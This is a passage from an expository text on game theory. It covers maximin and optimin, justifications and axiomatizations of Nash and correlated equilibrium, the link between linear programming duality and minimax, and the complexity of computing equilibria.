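The opposite ranking is just as robust, since games in which some equilibrium gives both players more than mutual maximin fill an open set whenever each player has at least two strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also compared the two rules across all symmetric games in which each player has three strategies and ranks the outcomes, and found that neither rule was better on balance. Their results refute the claim that maximin players always lose out, but don't show that a player should use maximin in a particular game.

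### Optimin

*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) tries to keep the caution of maximin without guarding against opponents who harm themselves. It treats a strategy profile as an agreement that nobody can enforce. Each player judges the agreement by the worst payoff they could get from keeping it, assuming that each of the others either keeps it too or deviates in a way that would be profitable if nobody else deviated. A profile is an optimin if no other profile improves one player's worst case without making another's worse.

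In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, for some fixed r, the player with the lower number, n, receives n + r, and the other receives n − r. When r = 2, the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, because the best reply to any higher number is one less. Naming 2 is also the maximin strategy.

If we consider only pure strategies, the optimin is for both to name 100. The only profitable departure is to 99, which earns 101 and leaves the other player with 97. Each player's worst case is therefore 97, far above the 2 they get in equilibrium. When r = 100, a player who stays at 100 could lose 98, and the optimin is for both to name 2. Ismail reports that people's choices in experiments shift as the optimin does, towards high numbers when r is small and low numbers when it is large.

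Ismail also proves that for every equilibrium there is an optimin whose worst case is at least as good for every player. But this worst case allows for only one step of reasoning by an opponent. A player who expects the other to name 99 does best to name 98, which leaves someone who keeps to 100 with 96, below the supposed worst case. Optimin excludes this because naming 98 is not profitable if the other player keeps to the agreement. It therefore depends on an assumption about how far ahead opponents reason, whereas a maximin guarantee does not.

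### Value and equilibrium as separate concepts

Sorin argues that value and equilibrium are different, complementary concepts, and that neither reduces to the other. He questions the common view that equilibrium extends the idea of value to general games, and that value is just the equilibrium payoff in the zero-sum case. Aumann and Maschler's game supports his argument, because the strategies that secure a player's value in it are not the equilibrium strategies.

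He also points to properties of the value that equilibrium payoffs lack. An additional strategy never lowers a player's value in a zero-sum game, because the player can ignore it, but it can lower the player's equilibrium payoff in a general game. If the chain store could only fight, the firm would stay out and the store would get 3. If the store can also accept entry, there is a new equilibrium in which it gets 1, the only equilibrium that does not rely on an empty threat.

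In a zero-sum game with many stages, we can often calculate the value one stage at a time, by replacing the rest of the game with its value. Sorin finds no similar method for equilibria in general games, because each player's strategy may depend on things that only that player has seen.

In a finite zero-sum game, the payoff at every equilibrium equals the value, so the value is a special case of an equilibrium payoff. The two theories also overlap outside zero-sum games. According to the folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of a game repeated forever are the feasible ones that give each player at least their security level. With two players, each can deter the other from deviating by threatening to respond with a minimax strategy.

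Sorin also links the minimax theorem to correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium by constructing a two-player zero-sum game whose optimal strategies correspond to the correlated equilibria. The minimax theorem is therefore enough to prove that these equilibria exist. It does not prove Nash's theorem, because the mediator's recommendations may be correlated, while the players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

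These links show that the concepts are less separate than Sorin's summary suggests, but his main distinction still holds. One player can secure a value alone, while an equilibrium is a property of all the players' strategies together. In equilibrium, Column cannot gain by departing. In a zero-sum game, Column's gain is Row's loss, so Row cannot lose if Column departs, and Row therefore has a guarantee. This guarantee does not follow when interests are not opposed. In Harsanyi's example, Column can depart from the equilibrium without lowering its own payoff and reduce Row's from 1.5 to 0.4.

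## Reasons to play a Nash equilibrium

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee a player less than a maximin strategy does, and we know it is a best response only if the other players play their strategies from the same equilibrium. To justify playing it, we therefore have to explain why the players would expect each other to play that equilibrium.

In his doctoral thesis, Nash explained equilibrium in two ways, as a prediction that rational players could work out and as a stable pattern of behaviour in a large population. According to Kuhn and colleagues, neither explanation appears in his other publications.

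### A prediction that survives being known

Nash argued that a rational prediction of play must be an equilibrium. He assumed that there is only one such prediction, that players can deduce it and use it, and that knowing it does not lead them to act differently. Suppose one player's predicted strategy is not a best response to the other's. That player can deduce both strategies and will switch to a better one, so the prediction will be wrong.

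Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar argument about zero-sum games, where it does not matter if the players have different equilibria in mind. In general games it does matter, so uniqueness is the hardest of Nash's assumptions to justify. In his own fifth example, neither player would have a reason to deviate from (a, α) or (b, β) if they expected it, so a player who understands the game perfectly still can't tell which to expect. Harsanyi and Selten tried to solve this problem with a theory that selects a single equilibrium for each game.

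Even when a game has only one equilibrium, the argument shows only that a correct prediction would have to be that equilibrium, not that rational players are predictable. If the equilibrium is mixed, knowing the prediction gives players no reason to depart from it or to follow it.

### Mass action

Nash's other explanation, which he called mass action, requires much less of the players. Each position in the game has its own large population, and people drawn at random from these populations play the game over and over. They don't need "full knowledge of the total structure of the game", but they learn from experience how well each of their pure strategies performs. If the share of people using each strategy is stable, everyone comes to use only strategies that do best against the current shares. The shares then form an equilibrium.

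In matching pennies, half of each population could always show heads and the other half always tails. Nobody randomises, but everyone faces an even chance of heads because they do not know whom they will meet.

The weak point is the assumption that the shares are stable, which Jörgen Weibull examined in his part of the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues. If people only copy strategies already in use, the shares can stay fixed without forming an equilibrium. In Nash's prisoner's dilemma, populations in which everyone plays a or α have nothing else to copy. But a few people who tried b would earn 10 instead of 1, and others would then copy them. Weibull showed that when people imitate successful strategies, any state that withstands small disturbances like this is an equilibrium. The populations may never settle down, but if they do, and every strategy was in use at the start, they settle on an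 equilibrium.

Mass action plausibly explains equilibrium play among drivers, who rarely meet the same person twice, and among animals, whose inherited behaviour needs no deliberation. It does little to explain why two governments negotiating a treaty for the first time would play an equilibrium.

### Agreements without enforcement

Players who can talk beforehand might agree on a strategy profile. If the profile is an equilibrium, nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone, so van Damme calls such an outcome self-enforcing. Otherwise, at least one player has an incentive to break the agreement.

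Sorin points out that once everyone hears the proposed profile, each player only has to check whether their own part is a best response to the rest. They do not need to know each other's payoffs, or even whether the proposal is an equilibrium.

But each player, in checking the agreement, assumes that the others will keep it. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann objected that a player may endorse an agreement without meaning to keep it. In the stag hunt, for example, a player who intends to hunt hare would still agree to hunt stag.

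An agreement is better evidence in Nash's fifth example. Suppose Row agrees to (b, β) but secretly plans to play a. Row would get −1 if Column played β and 1 if Column played α, so Row would not want Column to believe the agreement. Row benefits from agreeing to (b, β) only if Row intends to keep the agreement, and the same is true of Column.

Sorin gives a game in which one player has no reason to keep an agreement, although it is an equilibrium:

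| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Column's choice does not directly affect Column's own payoff, so Column cannot gain by switching from R, and (T, R) is an equilibrium. But Column would like Row to play B, which is Row's best response to L. Sorin argues that if Column knows Row's payoffs, and knows that Row is aware of this, Column will play L to get Row to choose B. This works only if Row expects L, but playing L does not lower Column's payoff even if Row plays T.

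### What common knowledge of rationality excludes

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce asked which strategies players could choose if their rationality were common knowledge and they had no other basis for predicting each other's choices. They called these strategies rationalizable. Each is a best response to some belief about the other players' choices, and that belief must be compatible with everyone's rationality.

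In two-player games, these are the strategies that remain after we repeatedly delete strictly dominated ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the equilibrium remains. But some games lose nothing. In the following example from Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, Column always gets 0, and the table lists only Row's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
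| **Top** | 0 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 |

Row should play top if Column plays right with probability above 1/3, and bottom if the probability is below 1/3. Column is indifferent, so Row can reasonably expect a probability above or below 1/3. Every strategy is therefore rationalizable.

Suppose Row expects left and plays bottom, but Column plays right. Row gets 0 and would have done better with top, so this is not an equilibrium. Row guessed wrong, but both players are rational, and their rationality can be common knowledge.

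### Equilibrium in beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know to exclude such mistakes. They first observe that if all players are rational and know their own payoffs and what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even without common knowledge.

Players seldom know what the others will do, so the main theorem for two players is about beliefs. If both players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know what each believes about the other's choice, then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

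To see why, suppose Column thinks Row might play some strategy. Column knows that Row is rational, and knows Row's payoffs and Row's belief about Column, so the strategy must be a best response to Row's belief. This is true of every strategy Column thinks Row might play, so Column's belief about Row is a mixture of best responses to Row's belief about Column. The same reasoning applies with the players exchanged.

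In matching pennies, each player must believe that the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, but neither has to randomise. Row may choose heads and Column tails, although these choices are not best responses to each other, because only the beliefs have to be in equilibrium. This removes the need to explain why anyone would mix in exactly the right proportions, but it also means that the theorem does not determine what Row should play.

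Harsanyi had explained in 1973 how such beliefs could arise. Suppose Row gets a tiny bonus for showing one side of the coin, and only Row knows which side. If Column shows each side half the time, Row should always show the side with the bonus. Column thinks either side is equally likely to carry the bonus, and so expects heads with probability one half. Harsanyi proved that almost all equilibria can be interpreted this way.

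With three players, we need stronger assumptions. Suppose Row and Column play matching pennies while a third player either takes 2 for certain or bets that the coins will match. The bet pays 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and the third player takes the 2. But suppose the third player thinks that each coin is equally likely to show either side and also that the coins will match three times out of four. The bet then seems to be worth 2.25, so the third player bets, which never happens in the equilibrium. This is possible even when everyone's beliefs and rationality are common knowledge.

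Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players requires a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Every player must also know the payoffs and know that all the players are rational, and the players' beliefs about each other's actions must be common knowledge. The other players then agree about what any given player will do, and these shared beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

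The assumption that players know each other's beliefs is hard to justify. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know the statistics behind a salesman's expectations, but they don't rely much on this example. They also call their approach descriptive. It identifies conditions under which beliefs are in equilibrium, but doesn't explain how players would come to meet them or why they should.

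### Brandl and Brandt's axioms

We can also set beliefs aside and ask what a general rule for playing games should be like. Such a rule assigns to every finite game at least one strategy profile, and often several. Brandl and Brandt impose three axioms on it:

- **Consequentialism:** if we add an exact copy of a strategy, the player may divide its probability between the original and the copy in any way, and nothing else changes. In matching pennies, it should not matter whether Row shows heads with the left hand or the right. A rule that tells players to expect all of the opponent's strategies equally often fails this test. With two ways of showing heads, Column would expect heads two-thirds of the time and switch to tails.
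- **Consistency:** if the rule selects the same profile in two games, it also selects that profile when a coin toss decides between the games and the players must choose before the toss. Consider the game with top and bottom, and its mirror image, in which left and right change places. In each game, it is an equilibrium for Row to play top and Column to mix evenly. This remains an equilibrium when the players don't know which game they are in.
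- **Rationality:** a strategy that strictly dominates all of a player's others has positive probability. In Nash's prisoner's dilemma, Row must sometimes play b. A rule that maximises the sum of the payoffs fails because it selects (a, α).

The only rule that satisfies all three axioms selects every Nash equilibrium and no other profiles. This may seem surprising, since the rationality axiom does not refer to best responses or expected payoffs. To see how the axioms combine, suppose that a rule selects a non-equilibrium profile in matching pennies, in which Row always shows heads and Column mixes evenly.

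1. Give Column a copy of tails and let Column play it with probability zero. By consequentialism, the rule still selects the profile.
2. Exchange the names of Column's original heads and tails. Column plays each half the time, so the rule selects the same profile after the exchange. By consistency, it also selects this profile in the average of the two games. There, both of these strategies earn Column 0 whatever Row does. The copy of tails still earns 1 against heads and −1 against tails.
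3. Give Row two copies of heads, also with probability zero. Row now has three unused strategies: these copies and tails. Average the game over every way of rearranging the three. Each becomes equivalent to playing heads two-thirds of the time and tails one-third. Against any of them, Column's copy of tails earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

The copy of tails now earns Column more than 0 whatever Row does, so it strictly dominates Column's other strategies. But Column never plays it, which violates the rationality axiom. Brandl and Brandt's general proof uses the same two operations, copying and averaging.

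The rule must also select every equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt show that any game with a given equilibrium is an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one, apart from copies. The rule must select something in each of those games, so it selects this equilibrium, and by consistency it also selects it in the original game. Any refinement that leaves out some equilibria therefore violates at least one axiom or selects nothing in some games.

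In 2019, Brandl and Brandt used the same three ideas for two-player zero-sum games and found that a rule for one player could select only maximin strategies. Unlike the later theorem, this result does not force the rule to select all of them.

### Which axiom to reject

A critic has most reason to reject consistency, because a strategy can be sensible in two games for different reasons, and tossing a coin to choose between the games can remove both reasons. Bottom is rationalizable in the game with top and bottom because Column might play left, and in the mirror image because Column might play right. When a coin toss chooses between the games, top earns 2 on average against either column and bottom earns 1, so bottom is no longer rationalizable.

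Trembling-hand perfection violates consistency in the same way. Suppose Column has a third strategy that gives Row a payoff of 2 whichever row is played. Bottom and this third column form a perfect equilibrium in each game, but this relies on Column playing left by mistake in the original and right by mistake in the mirror image. Once the coin toss combines the two games, top does better against either mistake, so the equilibrium is no longer perfect.

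Maximin strategies also violate consistency here. In both of the original two-column games, Row's maximin strategy is to play top a third of the time, which guarantees 4/3. When the coin decides which game is played, always playing top guarantees 2. Row was protecting against a different column in each game, and the toss makes both protections unnecessary. If the two games were zero-sum, this would not be a violation, because they would have no pair of optimal strategies in common. Column's optimal strategy would be to play left two-thirds of the time in one game and one-third in the other.

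Brandl and Brandt note that rationalizability fails the consistency axiom because players may justify a strategy with a belief that differs from what the others do. Consistency is much easier to accept if everyone already knows which profile they are playing. The axiom's appeal therefore depends on the correct expectations that were hard to explain with the other arguments.

A coin toss can also give players a reason to cooperate. Suppose a fair toss decides which of two games they play. In both games, (b, β) pays each player 1. In one game, (a, α) pays 4 to Row and 0 to Column, and in the other it pays 0 to Row and 4 to Column. All other cells pay nothing. In either game alone, one player would refuse to move from (b, β) to (a, α). Before the toss, however, (a, α) has an expected payoff of 2 for each player, so both would agree to move. A consistent rule that selects (b, β) in each separate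 game must still select it when the toss decides the game.

Another objection to consequentialism is that it makes the names of strategies irrelevant. In Nash's third example, (a, α) and (b, β) are equally good for both players, so a consequentialist rule that selects one must select the other. But people often use names and customs to coordinate. British drivers keep left because others do, although keeping right would work just as well.

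Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, avoids averaging payoffs. His four axioms concern adding and removing strategies:

- **Joint dominance:** if each player's strategy in a profile is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do, the profile is a solution.
- **Invariance to strictly dominated strategies:** removing such strategies does not change the solutions.
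- **Independence of irrelevant strategies:** a solution remains a solution when players lose strategies that are not part of it.
- **Merging consistency:** a profile that solves two smaller games also solves the game that combines their strategies.

Independence and invariance together rule out every strategy profile that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a rule selects (a, α) in the prisoner's dilemma. By independence, (a, α) must remain a solution if we remove β. But b strictly dominates a in the smaller game, so by invariance, removing a should not change the solutions. This is a contradiction, because (a, α) is impossible without a. The other two axioms ensure that the rule selects every equilibrium. Because the argument uses only rankings of strategy profiles, it also covers players who do not maximise expected utility, and games with no equilibrium, where the rule selects nothing.

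A cautious player would reject independence. In the game between the firm and the chain store, the maximin strategies are for the firm to stay out, because the store could fight, and for the store to accept entry. If we remove the store's option to fight, the firm should enter, even though fighting was not part of the maximin profile.

Someone who favours refinements would reject merging consistency. In Nash's sixth example, the doubtful equilibrium (b, β) is a solution if Column can play only β, and also if Row can play only b, since every payoff in these smaller games is 0. Merging them adds the cell (a, α), where both players get 1, and this cell is the reason to doubt (b, β).

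### Correlated equilibrium

The main alternative to Nash equilibrium is correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a recommendation for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know, and tells each player only their own. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by disobeying their recommendation. A traffic light, for example, can act as the mediator.

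Aumann's game of chicken shows what players can gain from this. Two drivers approach each other, and each can yield or go. These payoffs come from von Stengel, in *Correlated Equilibria*:

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver yields half the time. Yielding then earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 and going earns ½ × 5 = 2.5.

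Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the three cells in which at least one driver yields. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going earns 5 and yielding earns 4. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding and going both earn 2.5 on average. Neither driver gains by disobeying. Each averages (4 + 5 + 1)/3, or about 3.33, which is more than the 2.5 of the mixed equilibrium or the 3 they would average by tossing a coin to choose between the pure equilibria.

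The recommendations have to be private, because a driver who knew that the other would yield would always go. The wording must not reveal the other driver's move either. If the mediator said "yield" when the other driver was going and "give way" when the other was yielding, a driver who heard "give way" would go instead.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation contains no information about the others'. Aumann argued in 1987 that correlated equilibrium follows more directly from rationality than Nash equilibrium does. If the players have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge, the overall distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium, even if they don't know each other's beliefs. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* shows that players can also approach the set of correlated equilibria through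 simple adjustments based on regret.

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) finds that if a rule may select correlated strategies, Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium both satisfy suitable versions of consequentialism, consistency and rationality. The paper singles out correlated equilibrium by strengthening rationality to exclude all dominated strategies and by adding continuity and convexity. Convexity means that if two correlated strategies are acceptable, a coin toss between them is acceptable too. Nash equilibrium fails this condition. In chicken, a coin toss between the two pure equilibria makes one driver go exactly when the other yields, so their choices are not independent, as Nash equilibrium requires.

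One argument against replacing Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium is that players may have no mediator or shared signal. Correlated equilibrium also makes the problem of multiple equilibria worse, since it permits every Nash equilibrium, every mixture of them, and often more.

### Existence without a fixed-point theorem

Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* proves that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium by applying the minimax theorem to a specially constructed zero-sum game. Von Stengel's version of this game has two imaginary players, whom we can call the mediator and the tempter.

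The mediator chooses a strategy profile. The tempter chooses one of the original players and suggests that this player use strategy b whenever the mediator recommends strategy a. If the profile recommends a to that player, the mediator receives the amount the player would lose by switching to b, which is negative if the player would gain. Otherwise, the mediator receives 0.

A mixed strategy for the mediator is a probability distribution over profiles. If it guarantees the mediator at least 0, no suggestion from the tempter can benefit any player, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. By the minimax theorem, such a strategy exists if the mediator can earn at least 0 whenever he knows the tempter's mixed strategy before choosing his own, which is much easier than guaranteeing 0 without knowing it.

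Suppose that in chicken, the tempter chooses each driver half the time. The tempter suggests "go instead of yielding" to each driver with total probability 1/8, and "yield instead of going" with total probability 3/8. The mediator can reply by having each driver yield independently with probability 3/4. Since 3/4 × 1/8 = 1/4 × 3/8, the suggestions move as much probability from yielding to going as from going to yielding. Each driver's overall probability of yielding is therefore unchanged, and the other driver's choice is independent of it, so neither driver gains or loses on average and the mediator gets exactly 0.

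With more strategies, the mediator needs a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities for which the amount leaving each strategy equals the amount arriving. One always exists. Hart and Schmeidler prove this with the minimax theorem too, and *Properties and applications of dual reduction* (2008) points out that their argument therefore uses no fixed-point theorem. They also extend their existence result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

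The construction also shows why the proof does not establish Nash's theorem. The players choose independently in each of the mediator's replies, but the reply depends on what the tempter does. The minimax theorem turns these replies into a single distribution that works whatever the tempter does, and under that distribution the players' choices may be correlated.

Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar tried to close this gap by adding symmetry requirements. *Error in Nash existence proof* (Stein, 2010) explains why their proof failed. The proof assumed that strategies with the same payoffs were interchangeable, but recommendations to play such strategies, like "yield" and "give way", can reveal different things about the other players. In a counterexample by Hart, the independent reply they needed has probabilities that involve square roots, which their construction could not produce.

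## Finding the strategies by calculation and by repeated play

A proof that an optimal or equilibrium strategy exists may not help players find one. Computers can find optimal strategies quickly in two-player zero-sum games, even when the payoff matrix is large. In general games, finding an equilibrium appears to be hard, even when there are only two players and an approximate equilibrium would be enough. There is a similar difference between zero-sum and other games when players try to learn from experience instead.

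### Two linear programs for one game

We can find a maximin strategy by linear programming, because the goal and the constraints are both linear. Row chooses probabilities xᵢ and a number u to

maximise u, subject to x₁a₁ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ u for every column j.

The constraints keep u at or below Row's payoff against each column, so the largest possible u is Row's security level. Column chooses probabilities yⱼ and a number v to

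minimise v, subject to aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ ≤ v for every row i.

Every linear program has a dual, which has a variable for each constraint of the original and a constraint for each of its variables. Row's and Column's programs are duals of each other. This is easiest to see if we add a constant to all the payoffs to make them positive, which leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. We then divide Row's probabilities xᵢ by u to get rᵢ, and Column's by v to get sⱼ. Since the xᵢ add up to 1, the rᵢ add up to 1/u, so Row now minimizes their sum. By the same reasoning, Column maximizes the sum of the sⱼ.

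In the campaign game, adding 3 to each payoff gives 6 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row. The programs become:

- Row: minimise r₁ + r₂, subject to 6r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1 and 2r₁ + 4r₂ ≥ 1.
- Column: maximise s₁ + s₂, subject to 6s₁ + 2s₂ ≤ 1 and s₁ + 4s₂ ≤ 1.

All the variables must be at least zero. The solutions are r = (3/22, 4/22) and s = (2/22, 5/22), and both sums are 7/22. The value of the altered game is therefore 22/7, and subtracting 3 gives the original game's value, 1/7. Multiplying r by 22/7 gives Row's probabilities, 3/7 and 4/7.

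Column's sum never exceeds Row's. Multiplying each of Column's constraints by the matching rᵢ and adding them up shows that the total of all the terms rᵢaᵢⱼsⱼ is at most the sum of the rᵢ. Doing the same with Row's constraints and the sⱼ shows that this total is at least the sum of the sⱼ. This is called weak duality, and for games it is the inequality between the maximin and minimax values that we have already proved. By the strong duality theorem, if both programs have solutions that meet their constraints, their best results are equal, and the minimax theorem follows immediately.

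Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The popular simplex method instead moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of permitted solutions. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports two results from OpenAI in November 2026. The first is a proof that even the shortest route between two corners can have more steps than any polynomial allows, so no version of the simplex method is fast on every problem. The second is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, for which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The number of operations needed to solve a zero-sum game therefore does not depend on how many digits the payoffs have.

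### The gap in Dantzig's proof

In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his early ideas about linear programming to von Neumann. According to von Stengel, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. We have just derived the minimax theorem from duality. In 1951, Dantzig published a proof that the minimax theorem implies duality, but it had a gap.

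Consider a program that maximises c·z subject to Az ≤ b, where z is a list of numbers that are at least zero. Its dual minimises b·w subject to wA ≥ c. Dantzig constructed a symmetric zero-sum game in which each player has one option for each number in z, one for each number in w, and one extra option. The game's value is zero, and if t is the probability of the extra option, an optimal strategy satisfies

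Az ≤ tb, wA ≥ tc and b·w ≤ c·z.

If t is positive, z/t and w/t meet the constraints of their respective programs. By weak duality, b·w cannot then be less than c·z, so the two are equal and both solutions are optimal. If t is zero and b·w is less than c·z, at least one program has no solution that meets its constraints.

The difficulty arises when t is zero and b·w equals c·z. For example, suppose z is a single number, the only constraint is z ≤ 0, and c is zero. The program has the solution z = 0, but one optimal strategy in Dantzig's game puts all the probability on w, from which we can learn nothing about the program. Dantzig knew of the problem and assumed that if the extra option is a best response to every optimal strategy, some optimal strategy uses it.

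This assumption is true and matters only for special programs, but it is as strong as duality, which Dantzig used it to prove. Von Stengel shows that it amounts to a lemma of Albert Tucker's, which implies Farkas's lemma, which in turn implies duality without using games.

Ilan Adler repaired the proof in 2013 by showing how to use any method for solving zero-sum games to solve a linear program or establish that it has no optimal solution. Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny then constructed a single game whose optimal strategies directly provide either an optimal solution or a proof that none exists. Von Stengel gave a shorter proof than Adler's and showed that adding one row to Dantzig's game also removes the uninformative strategies. Each theorem can therefore be proved from the other, as von Neumann conjectured, although a complete proof took more than sixty years.

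### Following a path to an equilibrium

In a general two-player game, the indifference conditions are linear once we know which pure strategies each player uses. But a player with 20 pure strategies has over a million possible combinations, so there are about a trillion pairs of combinations to check. Lemke and Howson's algorithm avoids checking them all. We can see how it works in Nash's fifth example:

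| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

In an equilibrium, every pure strategy is either unused or a best response. The algorithm drops this condition for one strategy and follows the resulting path of strategy profiles. If that strategy is a and Row starts by playing it, Column's best response is α. Since a is a best response to α, every strategy now meets the condition, and the path has reached the equilibrium (a, α).

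We can also start from the equilibrium (b, β). Row raises the probability of a from zero, and β remains Column's only best response until that probability reaches 1/4, where α becomes equally good. Column then raises the probability of α from zero. When it reaches 3/8, a becomes as good for Row as b, so a no longer breaks the rule and the path has reached the mixed equilibrium.

In larger games, apart from special cases with ties, each corner of the path has only one way forward and one way back. The path therefore cannot branch or return to an earlier point, so it must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium. But Rahul Savani and von Stengel found games in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

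Christos Papadimitriou defined the complexity class PPAD in 1994 to describe problems of this kind. Its standard problem, End of the Line, concerns a network of 2ᵐ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. Two short programs describe the network, one calculating the next point after any given point and the other calculating the previous one. We know one point where a path starts, and we have to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the path from the known start has to end somewhere. But if m is 100, that path could have more than 10²⁹ steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

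A problem belongs to PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into End of the Line, and it is PPAD-complete if we can also efficiently translate End of the Line into it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. A fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium in such games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

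To translate End of the Line into a game, we need to perform arithmetic using players' equilibrium probabilities. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability p, and we want player 3 to choose heads with the same probability. We add player 2, who bets either that player 1 will choose heads or that player 3 will. Player 3 wins by choosing heads if player 2 bets on player 1, and by choosing tails if player 2 bets on player 3. If player 3's probability of heads were below p, player 2 would bet on player 1, and player 3 would then always choose heads. If it were above p, player 2 would bet on player 3, who would then always choose tails. Both cases are contradictory, so player 3's probability must equal p.

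Similar groups of players can add and compare numbers. We can connect these groups to build a game that calculates a continuous function and feeds the result back in as its input. Each equilibrium then corresponds to a fixed point, and we choose the function so that its fixed points give the ends of the paths. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) explains that such a network of calculations was the key intermediate step in Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng's proof for two players.

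Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, but cryptography provides some evidence that they are. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites papers going back to 2015 that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions.

### Looking for a particular equilibrium

The paths also have a direction. Each equilibrium in Nash's fifth example has an index, which is +1 for the two pure equilibria and −1 for the mixed one. If we give the algorithm's starting point an index of −1, every path runs from −1 to +1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is as hard as a version of End of the Line in which only a point where a path ends counts as a solution. This version is at least as hard as the original and may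 be harder. One reason to prefer an index of +1 is that an isolated equilibrium has this index exactly when we can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it.

Other requirements make the search much harder. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff, or whether it has more than one equilibrium. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of standard problems in scheduling, logic and design that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed how to turn a logical formula into a game. The game always has a poor equilibrium, and it has a better one exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

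Finding any single equilibrium is different, because one always exists. For correlated equilibrium, even the question about payoffs is easy. The condition that nobody gains by disobeying the mediator is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

### Approximate equilibria

Since exact equilibria are hard to find, we might accept a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. To give ε a consistent meaning, we scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

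Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that approximate equilibria can be simple. Suppose Row and Column each have N pure strategies, and let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium. We draw k of Row's strategies at random from x and k of Column's from y. Each player then mixes evenly over their k draws, counting repeats.

1. What a pure strategy of Row's earns against Column's draws is an average of k random payoffs, whose expected value is what it earns against y. By a standard inequality, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).
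2. There are 2N pure strategies to check, N for each player. If k is greater than 2 ln(4N)/ε², there is some chance that none of them is off by more than ε/2.
3. When that happens, Row can gain at most ε by switching. Every strategy Row drew was a best response to y, so it has lost at most ε/2 and no alternative has gained more than ε/2. The same is true of Column.

An approximate equilibrium of this simple form must therefore exist, and we can find it by trying every set of draws, without knowing x or y. With a million strategies per player and ε = 0.1, about 3,040 draws are enough, and doubling the number of strategies adds only about 140. Trying every set takes time N^(O(log N/ε²)). For a fixed ε, this is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The search is still far too slow for a game with a million strategies per player.

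In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich proved in September 2026, with the help of an OpenAI model, that no method can do much better than Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's if two conjectures hold. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent in their method's running time, and earlier results had left open the possibility that another method would only double it. Under the two conjectures, Golowich ruled this out when ε shrinks as the game grows but stays well above 1/√N. Aviad Rubinstein had already shown in 2016, assuming one of these conjectures, that quasi-polynomial time is necessary for some constant ε.

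The conjectures are:

- **ETH for PPAD:** solving End of the Line takes time that is roughly exponential in the length of the two programs that describe the network.
- **PCP for PPAD:** in games where many players each interact with only a few others, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if we may ignore a small fraction of the players.

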